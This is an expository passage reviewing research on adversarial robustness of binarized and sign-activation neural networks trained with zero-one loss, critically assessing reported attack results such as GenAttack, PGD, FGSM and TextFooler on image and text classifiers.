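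Measured robustness also depends on how attack success is defined. GenAttack, a genetic algorithm, tries to make a network assign a chosen wrong class. After 200 generations at a budget of 8, it had succeeded on 14.5% of ImageNet images with the full-precision ResNet-18 and on only 0.6% with XNOR-Net. But under the same attack, XNOR-Net assigned most images to other wrong classes, and its accuracy was 13.1%, lower than the full-precision network's 16.4%.

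### Sign networks trained without gradients

Surrogate gradients can cause problems, but Xue and colleagues trained networks with sign activations without using them. They changed a few weights at a time and kept the changes that reduced the number of misclassified training images, a count called the zero-one loss. These aren't binarized networks, because only the activations are binary and the weights are real numbers.

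The classifier took a majority vote of 100 networks, each with one hidden layer of 20 units, and had to distinguish only two CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes and cars. In a transfer attack with a budget of 0.125, it kept about 40% accuracy, while majority votes of 100 binarized networks and of 100 ordinary sigmoid networks fell to almost zero. The attacker trained a smooth substitute network, which may poorly approximate networks trained so differently.

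In a companion paper, *On the transferability of adversarial examples between convex and 01 loss models* (2020), Xue and colleagues also tried a white-box attack that moves the image against each hidden unit's weights in turn and stops if the classification changes. On MNIST at 0.3, a single sign network had 69.5% accuracy under this attack, but 42.3% on examples transferred from an ordinary network. The white-box attack therefore missed many adversarial examples, and the researchers acknowledge that a more powerful one may exist.

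The same paper reports a cleaner test on linear classifiers, for which a single FGSM-style step is the best possible attack. At a budget of 0.0625, this attack reduced accuracy on the two CIFAR-10 classes to 0.8% for a classifier trained with the zero-one loss and to zero for an ordinary one. Training with the zero-one loss therefore gave essentially no protection against an attacker who knew which direction to perturb the image.

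Later tests covered all 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. Xue and Roshan (2023), in *Accuracy of white box and black box adversarial attacks*, report that PGD left their ensemble with 31% accuracy and three comparison ensembles with almost none. One of the three used ReLU networks and was also trained without gradients, so they attribute the resistance to the zero-one loss. But neither that loss nor the sign activations have a useful gradient, so the 31% may again reflect PGD's failure to find adversarial examples that exist.

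The advantage also depends on the dataset. In *Gradient free sign activation zero one loss neural networks for adversarially robust classification*, Xue (2021) attacked similar ensembles using FGSM at 16/255. On the nine CIFAR-10 class pairs that include airplanes, the sign ensembles kept 20% to 66% accuracy, while ordinary ReLU ensembles kept less than 3%. On STL10, which has larger images and fewer training examples, the ReLU ensembles did better on seven of the nine corresponding pairs.

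Xue and Roshan (2024) turned to text in *Accuracy of TextFooler black box adversarial attacks on 01 loss sign activation neural network ensemble*. TextFooler uses a classifier's output probabilities to find important words, then replaces them with similar ones until the classifier errs. On film reviews, the sign ensemble kept 51% accuracy under attack, compared with 21.5% for a binarized one and 0% for an ordinary one.

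The sign ensemble computes its probabilities by counting eight votes, so they can take only nine values. If replacing a word doesn't change any vote, TextFooler can't detect that the word matters. Xue and Roshan give this lack of useful probabilities as one reason for the resistance. They also mention that a public challenge to attack their CIFAR-10 models "remains undefeated", but that is weak evidence unless we know how many people have tried.
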